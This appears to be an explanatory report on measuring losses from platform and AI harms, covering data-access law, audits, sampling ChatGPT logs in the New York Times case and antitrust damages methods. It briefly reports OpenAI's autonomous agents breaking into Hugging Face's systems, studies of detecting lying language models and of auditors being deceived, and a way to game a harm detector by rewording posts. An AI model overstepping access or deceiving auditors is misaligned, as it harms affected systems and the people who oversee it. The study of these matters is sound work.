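The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules that would oblige platforms to share data with online-safety researchers, but researchers gain no access under this power until ministers use it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how access has shrunk. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

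Under the same Act, when a coroner tells Ofcom, the communications regulator, about an investigation into a child's death, Ofcom must order the relevant online services to keep the child's data, normally for a year. An inquest can't decide whether a company is liable, so the duty doesn't produce a damages figure, but it stops routine deletion from destroying the records before the family has found a lawyer. The duty covers only children, so a similar rule would not have preserved the chats of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the adult who killed his mother after long conversations with ChatGPT.

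The United States has no federal version of Article 40. Senators have more than once introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, proposes audits of companies developing the most advanced AI models.

State and city laws set specific but narrow requirements. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which concern death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Ordinary fraud would probably not count, however many people it affected. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary comparing selection rates between groups. If an employer selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The summary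 doesn't identify anyone the tool rejected.

California's employment regulations are better suited to estimating damages. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The records should therefore still exist when a claimant's lawyer requests them in discovery, although the rule doesn't entitle applicants to see them.

### What an audit can establish

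An audit is an examination of a system or set of records against a stated standard. The DSA requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The reports cover whether a platform's safeguards are adequate, which doesn't require calculating what users lost.

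A more technical audit can come closer to estimating a loss by measuring how a system treats different people. To study what an auditor needs for this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's internal workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

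One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor of hiring software may not need the company's trade secrets, but it does need many queries. If the software accepts about half of all applicants, 100 test applications split between two groups give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points requires about 2,500 applications.

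A gap in selection rates is one input to a loss estimate. If a tool selects older applicants 5 percentage points less often than equally qualified younger ones, and 20,000 older people applied, it selected about 1,000 fewer of them than it would have at the younger applicants' rate. The number of older applicants and the mix of qualifications among real applicants have to come from the employer's records.

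Access mattered much more when the audited company might cheat. In the second task, the company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting these substitutions, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the probability of rating a substituted answer as more suspicious than an honest one from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average.

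In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. They scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, even with full access and the most data. An auditor's success rate on known cases is therefore a poor guide to how much it misses elsewhere.

The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and some of the reported results are the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well an auditor would usually do. The researchers also left logs out of the experiment, which is the most important omission for loss estimates, although they suggest adding them.

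Reading source code has similar limits. X has published much of the code that chooses posts for users' timelines. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced it from the timeline back to its inputs and found 13 points where it relies on models, lists or settings that X didn't publish. For example, one factor that lowers the ranking of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow has a default of 0.75, but X can set another value in the live system. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

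When no law gives an auditor rights, the company sets the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident. Such findings can still be valuable, but a damages expert working under the same terms could not investigate an unexpected gap in the logs or show the court the figures behind an estimate.

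### Passing the audit without reducing the harm

Regulators increasingly judge platforms by scores, such as the average harmfulness of what they recommend to children. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform can improve its score without making anyone safer. Its invented catalogue contains four harmless items and three harmful posts, each of which has an original version and an equally harmful reworded version. The automated detector scored the originals 0.85 to 0.95 and the reworded versions 0.10 to 0.15.

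Suppose the platform passes if its average score is 0.10 or less. Its most profitable choice is then to show everyone the reworded version of one harmful post. The platform scores 0.10 and passes, although everything its users see is harmful.

Burnat and Davidson's solution is to give every version of a post the highest score that any version received. With the same pass mark, the platform's best choice then contains no harmful posts at all, and with a pass mark of 0.20 about 7% are harmful. The method also gives a ceiling on harm:

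**harmful share ≤ average score ÷ lowest top score of any harmful post**

The average score was 0.20 and the lowest of the top scores was 0.85, so at most 23.5% of what users saw was harmful. If the platform showed posts a billion times, at most 235 million of those showings were harmful, and a damages expert could use that figure as an upper limit on exposure.

The ceiling holds only if the auditor has grouped and labelled the versions correctly. One mislabelled version can break it, because the platform could show that version to everyone. The ceiling also doesn't cover new versions missing from the auditor's list. It would not have caught Meta's cleanup of its Ad Library in Japan, where staff deleted, rather than reworded, the advertisements that regulators were likely to find. Burnat and Davidson tested only synthetic catalogues, so how often platforms do this with recommendations is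 unknown.

### Secure rooms and supervised queries

Companies that share sensitive data often keep it on a controlled system, where researchers can analyse it but not export it. Meta and TikTok both provide such systems. Under the 2025 EU regulation, a regulator can require one, and either the platform or a third party can run it. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, record what they do and supply enough computing power.

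In a secure room, the expert can look for duplicates, test accounts and missing months, but can't check whether the company loaded everything. If the platform runs the room, banks may be unwilling to put their customers' payments in it. A neutral operator could receive records from both, replace the names with matching codes and let the expert calculate losses for people who appear in both sets.

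Alternatively, the expert writes a query, the company runs it on its own system while a neutral observer watches, and the expert receives only the totals. This exposes less about users, which makes it easier to negotiate. But the expert never sees the individual records, so errors in the data can enter the totals undetected. The observer can confirm that the company ran the right query, but not that the table was complete.

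An expert can test both arrangements using records whose contents they already know. Suppose victims have 200 dated screenshots of scam advertisements, and the company's data contain only 150 of those showings. If the company lost or left out other showings at the same rate, a total of three million showings should be closer to four million. Four million would be too high if the company had already deleted the advertisements that victims complained about, because the screenshotted advertisements would then be missing more often than the rest.

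## Estimating a total from a sample of logs

Even a complete set of records can be too big to search. ChatGPT's users had produced tens of billions of conversations by 2025, and OpenAI compresses most of them for storage, so someone has to unpack a conversation before searching its text. An expert in this position searches a sample and scales up the result, which statisticians call extrapolation:

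**total = cases found ÷ records searched × records in the frame ÷ detection rate**

The sampling frame is the set of records an expert can sample from. The detection rate is the share of real cases in the sample that the expert's check finds. Suppose the frame is a platform's 500,000 advertisements, and the expert checks 1,000 of them and finds 20 scams. That is 2% of the sample, which gives an estimate of 10,000 scams in all. If the detection rate is only 80%, the estimate rises to 12,500.

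Scaling up only works if the sample resembles the frame. In a random sample, every record in the frame has the same chance of selection. A random sample can still differ from the frame by chance, but the expert can calculate how large the error is likely to be, which nobody can do for records that a person picked out.

In a stratified sample, the expert divides the frame into groups, draws at random from each and scales each group up separately. This helps when the cases cluster in a small group. For example, ChatGPT conversations that use web retrieval, where the system fetches current web pages to write its answer, are more likely to contain a news article than conversations about recipes are. In an invented frame, 2 billion web conversations contain 20 copied articles per million, and 38 billion others contain 0.2 per million. A random sample of 20 million would include only about a million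 web conversations, and its estimate would typically be off by about 20%. Drawing 10 million from each group cuts the typical error to about 13%, which a random sample would need about 50 million conversations to match.

The copyright cases that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI are the best-documented attempt to do this with chatbot logs. The publishers want to show how often ChatGPT gave users the text of their articles, and the two sides have disputed every term in the formula.

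### Deletion and the preservation order

The Times sued in December 2023 and wrote to OpenAI the next month, asking it to keep ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that it could not keep every conversation indefinitely and would continue to follow its privacy policies. In a brief filed in May, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the Times did not object until ten months after that reply.

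OpenAI keeps conversations searchable for 30 days, then compresses the ones it retains and deletes those that users erased or marked as temporary. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued. They say it also destroyed virtually all the logs from its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. OpenAI responds that users own the conversations and chose to delete them.

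On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied only from then on, so a sample could not include conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. OpenAI asked her to withdraw the order, saying that it had started keeping some of the conversations in a separate database but that keeping all of them would take months of engineering.

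An estimate from the remaining logs could be biased if the deleted conversations differ from them. The publishers argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to erase the conversation afterwards. OpenAI calls this speculation. The opposite is also possible, since people may mostly delete embarrassing or personal conversations, which seldom contain news articles.

OpenAI proposed comparing two random samples, one of conversations it normally keeps and one that mixes those with conversations it would normally delete. Mixing them makes it hard to detect a difference between kept and deleted conversations. Suppose a sample of 20 million kept conversations contains 24 copied articles, and deleted conversations contain them three times as often. If deleted conversations make up 10% of a mixed sample of the same size, it would contain about 29 copied articles, a difference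 that often arises by chance. A sample of 20 million deleted conversations would contain about 72, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

The publishers rejected the proposal. The court later ordered a sampling exercise to look into the deletions, but the public version of the publishers' motion blacks out the results and the share of all conversations that OpenAI had deleted by March 2025. An outsider would need that share to correct the total.

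### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that each additional conversation adds to the cost of retrieval. The publishers eventually agreed to 20 million, although they say they reserved the right to ask for more.

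In August 2025 the publishers sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations to retrieve. OpenAI (2025), in a December brief, says that they chose these from a list of metadata it had given them, such as the date of each conversation. Letting the publishers choose keeps the company from picking harmless conversations, but a conversation missing from OpenAI's list could not end up in the sample. The publishers describe the sample as carefully selected to represent all of ChatGPT's outputs. An expert would want to know whether it was drawn at random, because otherwise the usual calculation of sampling error doesn't apply.

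Accounts of what share of the logs was sampled differ by a factor of ten. The court put it at less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI had kept, which implies more than 40 billion logs. Some press reports, including one in the National Law Review, say 0.5%, which implies only 4 billion. The court's figure fits better with OpenAI's statement in May 2025 that searching everything would involve over 60 billion records. Scaling up from the press figure would give a total at least ten times too small.

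In *Concord v. Anthropic*, another dispute from the same period, music publishers are suing the maker of the chatbot Claude. The judge refused to order a search of six months of prompts and outputs, citing technical infeasibility and burden, and the parties used a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs. The unit of sampling matters when comparing this sample with the 20 million ChatGPT records, because a pair is one message and one reply, while each ChatGPT record is a whole conversation that can include many pairs. If conversations averaged four pairs (an invented figure), Anthropic's sample would equal 1.25 million conversations, a sixteenth of OpenAI's.

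### What OpenAI had to produce

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI refused and offered instead to search it for keywords and matching runs of words, then hand over only the relevant conversations. In a letter to the court in November, OpenAI (2025) said that the publishers and their expert had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to contain relevant outputs. It added that the Times had resisted handing over 82,150 logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, calling the request disproportionate.

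The publishers had also told the court that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT logs were relevant. That range is the share of conversations in which people were seeking information, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI objected that asking how to poach an egg also counts as seeking information. It was right that the range has little bearing on how often ChatGPT copies articles. An expert who multiplied 40 billion by 14% would be estimating how many conversations sought information, not how many contained copied articles.

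Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November, partly because Anthropic had produced all of its 5 million pairs. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had done so voluntarily. On December 3 she refused to reconsider, reasoning that conversations without copied articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. The law firm Pearl Cohen's summary, *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, lists the cut from billions of logs to 20 million among the safeguards that satisfied the court on privacy. The smaller sample therefore protected users better but made the estimate less precise.

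The orders have a statistical benefit that the judges didn't mention in their reasons. If OpenAI had handed over only the conversations its search matched, the publishers' expert couldn't have found out what the search missed. With the whole sample, the expert can read a few thousand unmatched conversations, or try a different search, and estimate the detection rate.

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Judge Wang gave the number of logs as 15.4 million, which works out to over 1,200 redactions per log, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI, which had described its redactions as "intentionally robust", supplied a version with fewer of them on January 22, a week before the end of fact discovery. The publishers say this version still hides many of their names and web addresses, which are obvious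 search terms.

The publishers also say the sample no longer matched their list. They say OpenAI had replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". These replacements make up about 8.7% of the sample. Elsewhere in the motion, the publishers put the total at 10%, or over two million, which is more than these figures add up to. They also allege that the replacements left too few conversations that used web retrieval.

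### Another 88 million logs

On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. She also found that the company's designated witness had not been properly prepared for his deposition. The publishers say OpenAI had collected the larger set by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal project on regurgitation (the near-exact repetition of existing text). OpenAI later said the publishers had been able to inspect this set since April 2025.

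Adding the 88 million conversations to the original 20 million could badly distort the total. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the 88 million date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation. The publishers say that they also lack web-retrieval data. They probably contain more text that the model had memorised, so they belong in a separate stratum.

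To see the size of the problem, suppose that 4 billion conversations predate the filter and 36 billion came after it, and that the samples contain the following invented numbers of copied articles:

| Group | Sample | Copies found | Rate per million | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 88 million | 880 | 10 | 40,000 |
| After the filter | 20 million | 16 | 0.8 | 28,800 |

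The estimates for the two groups add up to 68,800 copies. Pooling the samples would give 896 copies in 108 million conversations, which scales up to about 332,000. That total is nearly five times too high because the early conversations make up 81% of the pooled sample but only 10% of the frame.

Even the separate estimate for the early group depends on how OpenAI's staff chose the 88 million. The company told the court that these sets were "non-representative" and that they came from the same universe of conversations as the 20 million. Both statements can be true, because engineers studying regurgitation might well collect conversations in which they expect to find it.

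### The sanctions motion

The publishers' July 2026 motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it already had tools for searching millions of conversations and had stripped identifying details from 78 million.

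In 2025, OpenAI said it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of conversations, but not on the compressed archive. In August 2026, it responded to the publishers' sanctions motion by accusing them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company called the disputed conduct routine discovery practice. The court had announced no decision on the motion by early December 2026.

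A ruling for the publishers would not give them a total. A finding of "substantial and systematic" copying could help establish liability, but a jury would still need a number to calculate damages. The publishers want to keep using the sample, but only to illustrate how OpenAI's products work.

### From 24 outputs to 48,000

In October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). It said the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates.

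Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. For an illustrative frame of 40 billion conversations, that gives 48,000 verbatim outputs.

When cases are rare, the number found varies from one random sample to another by roughly its own square root, which is about 5 for 24 finds. Statisticians usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of random samples. For 24 finds, the interval is 15.4 to 35.7, or about 0.8 to 1.8 per million conversations. Scaled up to 40 billion conversations, that is 31,000 to 71,000 cases.

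The precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases found, so it doesn't matter much that the sample is only 0.05% of the frame. Larger samples help because they contain more cases. If the true rate is 1.2 per million, the three sample sizes that the parties discussed would typically have given these results:

| Sample | Expected finds | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 24 | 31,000 to 71,000 |
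| 120 million | 144 | 40,500 to 56,500 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,680 | 45,700 to 50,400 |

At this rate, a sample of 5 million, the size used in *Concord*, would contain about six cases, and the upper end of the resulting interval would be six times the lower end.

The publishers had reason to think a sample of 20 million conversations would be enough. If 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained their material, as they estimated, the sample would include 200 to 1,200 of them. Even 200 would give an interval of about 14% either way. OpenAI's expert found far fewer, possibly because the publishers' estimate was too high, because it covered more than verbatim copying, or because the search missed some cases.

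Even if none of the 24 outputs came from a particular publisher's articles, the true rate for that publisher could be as high as 0.15 per million, or 6,000 outputs across the frame. By rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of records searched. Neither a small publisher nor OpenAI can therefore treat a sample with no matches as proof that ChatGPT never copied that publisher's articles.

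The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but one conversation can contain several copied articles. If the 24 cases came from eight conversations with three each, the sample would contain only eight independent cases. The interval would then widen to between 21,000 and 95,000, while the estimate would stay at 48,000.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. Other errors can be larger, and drawing a bigger sample doesn't reduce them.

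**Missing conversations.** Suppose the 8.7% of conversations that OpenAI replaced had contained verbatim outputs ten times as often as the rest. The estimate would then be 0.913 + (0.087 × 10) = 1.78 times as high, at about 85,000, which is well above the top of the interval. If the replaced conversations had contained none, the estimate would fall by less than 9%, to about 44,000. Missing records can therefore raise this total much more than they can lower it. Ten times is an extreme assumption, but the deletions and the processing error may not have been random. If long conversations were more likely to cause the error, for example, the missing conversations would be more likely than the rest to contain a whole article.

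The replaced conversations are only the visible part of the problem. Conversations that OpenAI deleted before it drew up the metadata list could not be selected. If there were 10 billion of these (an invented number) with the same rate as the rest, they would add 12,000 outputs. At three times the rate, they would add 36,000.

**Missed cases.** Verbatim matching excludes paraphrases by design, so an estimator who wants to count them needs a different definition of a match. It can also miss exact copies if the redactions broke up the text. The expert can measure how often this happens by applying the same redactions to conversations known to contain copied articles and then running the search on them. If it finds 120 of 200, the detection rate is 60%, and the 24 finds imply 40 real cases and a total of 80,000. If the replaced conversations also had ten times the rate of copying, the total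 would be about 142,000.

**False cases.** The estimate could also be too high. Publishers' staff and lawyers prompted ChatGPT to reproduce articles as evidence for the lawsuits, and some of those conversations could be in the sample. OpenAI says they manipulated ChatGPT, for instance by threatening "thermonuclear war". If four of the 24 were such tests, the estimate for ordinary users would drop to 40,000. OpenAI also disputes who owns many of the articles, so some verbatim outputs might not infringe the rights of any publisher in the case.

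The estimate depends on using the right denominator. At the January hearing, Judge Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs, and it is unclear why her number was lower than 20 million. If the expert could search only 15.4 million, the rate would be 1.56 per million and the total about 62,000. The population being estimated also has to match the sample. The publishers' request covered conversations up to November 2024, so a rate from that period is not a sound basis for estimating how often newer models copied articles in 2026.

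I would trust the 24 as a sign that exact copying of these articles was rare in the conversations OpenAI kept.

The estimate tripled only when the errors were all large and in the same direction, and even 142,000 outputs in 40 billion conversations is fewer than four per million. The evidence is much weaker for deleted conversations, API logs and answers that reword an article.

### Why a count of outputs is not a loss

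Converting the 48,000 copies into a sum of money requires more information. US copyright law lets claimants choose statutory damages, which are awarded for each work and covered in a later section. The publishers argue that these damages are owed for each article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), and OpenAI disputes this. On the publishers' view, 48,000 copies of one article would count once, and one copy each of 48,000 articles would count 48,000 times.

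The expert can't estimate the number of different articles by multiplying, because a larger sample would keep turning up articles already found. The statistician Anne Chao devised a way to estimate a minimum from the number of items that appear only once or twice. Suppose that 20 articles appear once among the 24 outputs and two appear twice, which makes 22 different articles. Chao's formula adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

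**22 + 20² ÷ (2 × 2) = 122**

ChatGPT probably copied at least 122 different articles across the frame, and the real number could be in the thousands. The estimate is shaky because so few articles appeared more than once, and one more article appearing twice would change it a lot.

A claimant seeking actual losses has to know how much the publisher lost on each copy. Some readers would have paid for the article, while others already subscribed or would never have bought it. If the publisher lost a hypothetical $1 per copy, 48,000 copies would amount to $48,000, far less than the millions of dollars OpenAI says it has spent on discovery.

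The publishers' larger claims are that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT uses current articles to write its answers. These claims don't depend on this count. A reader who gets a good summary from ChatGPT may never visit the publisher's site, and a search for verbatim text would not find that answer. Measuring that loss requires estimating how many readers would have visited if ChatGPT had not answered them.

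### A checklist for judging a sample

1. **Frame.** Ask which records could not have ended up in the sample, such as deleted conversations, business accounts or other products. The total covers only what was in the frame.
2. **Period.** Check that the sample and the records it represents cover the same dates, and ask when the company changed its models or filters.
3. **Selection.** Find out who chose the records and whether they used a random method. Someone else should be able to repeat the draw from the same list.
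4. **Unit.** Establish whether a record is a message, a conversation or an account, and whether several cases can come from one record.
5. **Replacements.** Compare the records requested with those received. Ask for the reason for each substitution, and for whatever metadata survives on the originals.
6. **Definition.** Get the exact rule for what counts as a case, including how many matching words make a copy "verbatim".
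7. **Detection.** Ask the expert to run the search on known cases after the same redactions, and to read some of the records that the search rejected.
8. **Finds.** Look at the number of cases behind the percentage. Fewer than about 20 give a wide range, however many records the expert searched.
9. **Denominator.** Ask how many records the expert could actually search, and recalculate the total if the size of the frame is in dispute.
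10. **Sensitivity.** Recalculate the total with a higher rate among the missing records. If a plausible rate moves it outside the confidence interval, the expert should report the wider range.

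## Working out what would have happened otherwise: methods from antitrust

No log records the visits that publishers lost because ChatGPT answered their readers' questions, since those visits never happened. Customers of a price-fixing cartel have the same difficulty, because no invoice shows what they would have paid without the cartel. Economists have several ways to estimate that price, and the European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011) collected them in draft guidance for judges. The final Practical Guide of 2013 is nearly identical, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages*.

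The methods estimate an overcharge, which is the price customers paid minus the price they would have paid without the misconduct.

### The basic comparisons

In an invented example, landlords in one city illegally coordinate their rents, and the city's rent index rises from 100 to 112. In a similar city, the index rises from 100 to 107. Tenants in the first city pay $200 million in rent at the higher level.

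**Before-and-after** compares the affected market with its own past:

**overcharge = price during − price before = 112 − 100 = 12**

This includes every other reason why rents rose, such as higher property taxes.

**Comparison market** sets the affected market against a similar one over the same period:

**overcharge = price in affected market − price in comparison market = 112 − 107 = 5**

The method works here only because rents in both cities started at 100. If rents in the second city had always been 10% lower, it would count that old gap as overcharge.

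**Difference-in-differences** removes both problems by comparing the changes:

**overcharge = (112 − 100) − (107 − 100) = 5**

The tenants' $200 million already includes the overcharge, so the expert divides the overcharge of 5 by 112, which gives about 4.5%, or about $8.9 million. Dividing by the old price of 100 would give $10 million, which is too much. The before-and-after method alone would have given $21.4 million.

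Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that rents in the two cities would have moved in parallel without the misconduct. An expert can check whether they did so in earlier years. If rents in the first city usually rose 2 points more over a period of the same length, the estimated overcharge falls to 3 points and the loss to $5.4 million.

### Regression and cost-based estimates

A regression is a statistical method for separating several influences on a price. The expert collects prices for many months and fits an equation such as this one:

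**price = a + (b × misconduct) + (c × cost) + (d × demand) + error**

"Misconduct" is an indicator that equals 1 in months with misconduct and 0 in all others. The software finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the data, and b is the overcharge. Suppose demand is steady, the fitted equation is rent = 20 + (0.8 × cost) + (5 × misconduct), and the landlords' cost index rises from 100 to 108.75. The predicted rent is then 107 without misconduct and 112 with it.

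If the standard error of b is 2, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9, and the loss could be anywhere from $1.8 million to $16 million.

The choice of other variables matters just as much. Leaving out a cost that rose during the misconduct makes b too big. Including rents at neighbouring buildings can make it too small, because their owners may have raised rents when the coordinating landlords did. An expert with plenty of data from clean months can fit the equation to those months only and use it to predict the later prices. This avoids assuming that the misconduct did not change how costs affect prices.

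A cost-based estimate builds the missing price from the seller's costs:

**overcharge = price paid − unit cost × (1 + competitive margin)**

With a unit cost of 93 and a margin of 15%, the competitive rent is 107 and the overcharge is 5. Lowering the margin to 14% raises the estimated loss by nearly a fifth. The defendant usually holds the cost records. A firm with little competition may also have let its costs grow, which would make the estimated overcharge too small.

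### A contaminated comparison market

The comparison market has to be free of the misconduct. Suppose landlords in the second city used the same illegal arrangement and it added 3 points to their rents, so that clean rents there would have reached only 104. The true overcharge in the first city is then 8, and the loss is $14.3 million. Difference-in-differences still gives 5 and $8.9 million, which misses 38% of the loss. In general:

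**estimated overcharge = true overcharge − effect of the misconduct on the comparison market**

The same bias appears if nobody in the second city did anything wrong but rents there rose because tenants moved in to escape the higher rents in the first. An unrelated event can bias the estimate in the other direction. If a large employer closed in the second city and rents rose only to 102, the estimated loss would double to $17.9 million.

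An expert can repeat the calculation with several comparison cities, dropping one at a time, and look for a city where no landlord used the arrangement. When the arrangement runs through pricing software, finding such a city may require the vendor's customer list.

### The trucks litigation

In 2016 the European Commission found that Europe's main truck makers had colluded. Royal Mail and the telecoms group BT then sued one of them, DAF, in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist British court. DAF held the records of its own prices and costs.

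In *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023), the Competition Appeal Tribunal set the overcharge at 5%. DAF's expert had put it at 0%, while the claimants' figures ranged from about 9% to 11%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Reflections on Experts, Pass-On and Other Important Lessons*. The tribunal used the "broad axe", the English legal rule that an approximate amount will do once a claimant has proved some loss. The Court of Appeal dismissed DAF's appeal on 27 February 2024, according to Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal issues judgment in first Trucks damages claim* (2024).

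An estimate of a 5% overcharge must specify what the 5% is a percentage of. Cleary Gottlieb describes it as 5% of everything the claimants spent on DAF trucks, while Clifford Chance's *In It for the Long Haul* (2024) describes a 5% increase in prices. On £100 million of purchases, the first is £5 million and the second is £4.76 million.

A result close to the midpoint also creates a bad incentive. If claimants expect judges to choose a figure near the midpoint, an expert who estimates 20% helps them more than one who estimates 10%, even if 10% is the better estimate. Judges can reduce this incentive by explaining which parts of each expert's work they accept.

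### *Kent v. Apple*: finding a competitive commission

Rachael Kent, a British academic, sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million users of its devices. She argued that Apple's App Store charged developers too much commission, at a headline rate of 30%, and that developers passed part of it on to users. In *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the claim for October 2015 to November 2024, finding that Apple had unlawfully shut out competitors and charged excessive prices.

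The judges had to decide what Apple would have charged with competition. Apple proposed a comparison with Google's app store, which also charged a 30% commission and kept more than 90% of its market. That comparison would have suggested little or no overcharge. The judges rejected it because there were credible signs that Google had market power too, which would make its store a contaminated comparison market. Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial* describes a London trial that began in October 2026 over a claim that Google abused its dominance in Android apps.

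The judges used shops for PC games as their comparison instead. Steam, the largest, had cut its headline commission for its biggest sellers to 20% after Epic Games entered the market at 12%, a rate that Microsoft then copied. The judges raised the lower end of this 12% to 20% range to 15% to allow for Apple's brand, and took the midpoint, 17.5%, as the rate for distributing apps. For handling payments inside apps they chose 10%, the headline rate of the payment company Paddle, although Paddle's customers paid 6% to 7% on average.

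Kent's economist, Hal Singer, also built simulation models, which predict prices from assumptions about how firms compete. For payments, a model that assumed Apple had half the market predicted a commission of 9.1%. Apple's economist found that the same model predicted 12.16% with a 70% share and 21.34% with 90%. Changing one uncertain input could more than double the predicted commission, so the judges treated the models as illustrations.

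Apple also argued that it would have made up for a lower commission by charging developers for its software tools, but none of its witnesses, including its current finance chief, explained what it would have charged. The judges refused to fill that gap in Apple's favour. This is a useful precedent for claims against AI companies, because a company that says it would have acted differently should have to describe how. The judges also assumed competitive prices from the first day of the claim, instead of letting the commission fall gradually as rivals appeared. A gradual fall would have let Apple benefit from the time it takes competitors to recover from being shut out.

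### How much of the overcharge reached users

Developers paid the commission, so Kent needed a pass-on rate, the share of the overcharge that developers added to their prices. Suppose a developer sells an app for price p, pays a commission of t, and spends c on serving each customer. Its profit per sale is:

**(1 − t) × p − c = (1 − t) × (p − c ÷ (1 − t))**

The commission therefore works like an increase in the cost per customer from c to c ÷ (1 − t). If c is £2, a 10% commission makes it £2.22 and a 30% commission makes it £2.86, so the developer has a reason to raise its price. If c is zero, the commission doesn't change the most profitable price. A music service that pays royalties on every subscriber should pass on much of the commission to its customers, whereas a seller of virtual coins in a game may pass on none of it.

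The evidence fitted this pattern loosely:

- **Music streaming.** The European Commission had found that Spotify and others raised a monthly subscription from €9.99 to €12.99 when they started paying Apple's commission. That is a pass-on rate of 90% to 95%.
- **Apple's data.** Apple had reduced its commission for certain groups of developers, and its expert, Lorin Hitt, found that most prices didn't fall. He used difference-in-differences for two of the four reductions. One applied only to developers earning under $1 million, who may have avoided anything that would push them over the limit. The judges also noted that firms usually pass on cost cuts less than cost increases, and Kent's case was about an increase.
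- **Singer's demand models.** The judges gave these no weight. Price explained less than 1% of the variation in the data, and Singer had tried to correct for bias with a variable that he had calculated from price itself.

The judges concluded that pass-on probably ranged from zero to 90% across developers, that nobody knew how it was distributed, and that 50% was fair. The money depends heavily on this choice. Kent's lawyers had calculated losses on in-app payments at a 50% rate, before interest. Scaling their figures gives the following totals in millions of pounds:

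| Competitive commission | 25% passed on | 50% passed on | 90% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 406 | 811 | 1,460 |
| 15% | 272 | 544 | 980 |
| 20% | 139 | 278 | 500 |

The tribunal's findings correspond to £811 million. App distribution adds only about £12 million, because most apps are free to download. The commission rates are fairly well supported, since the judges could look at what real competitors charged. The 50% figure is much weaker, because it is the middle of a range that covers almost every possibility.

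### The appeal and the limits of the broad axe

The final sum had not been set by December 2026. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's July 2026 order, *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2026), requires the two sides to exchange calculations and adds simple interest at 8% a year. Apple doesn't have to pay until any appeal is over. Kent's lawyers have put damages and interest at £1.2 billion, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*.

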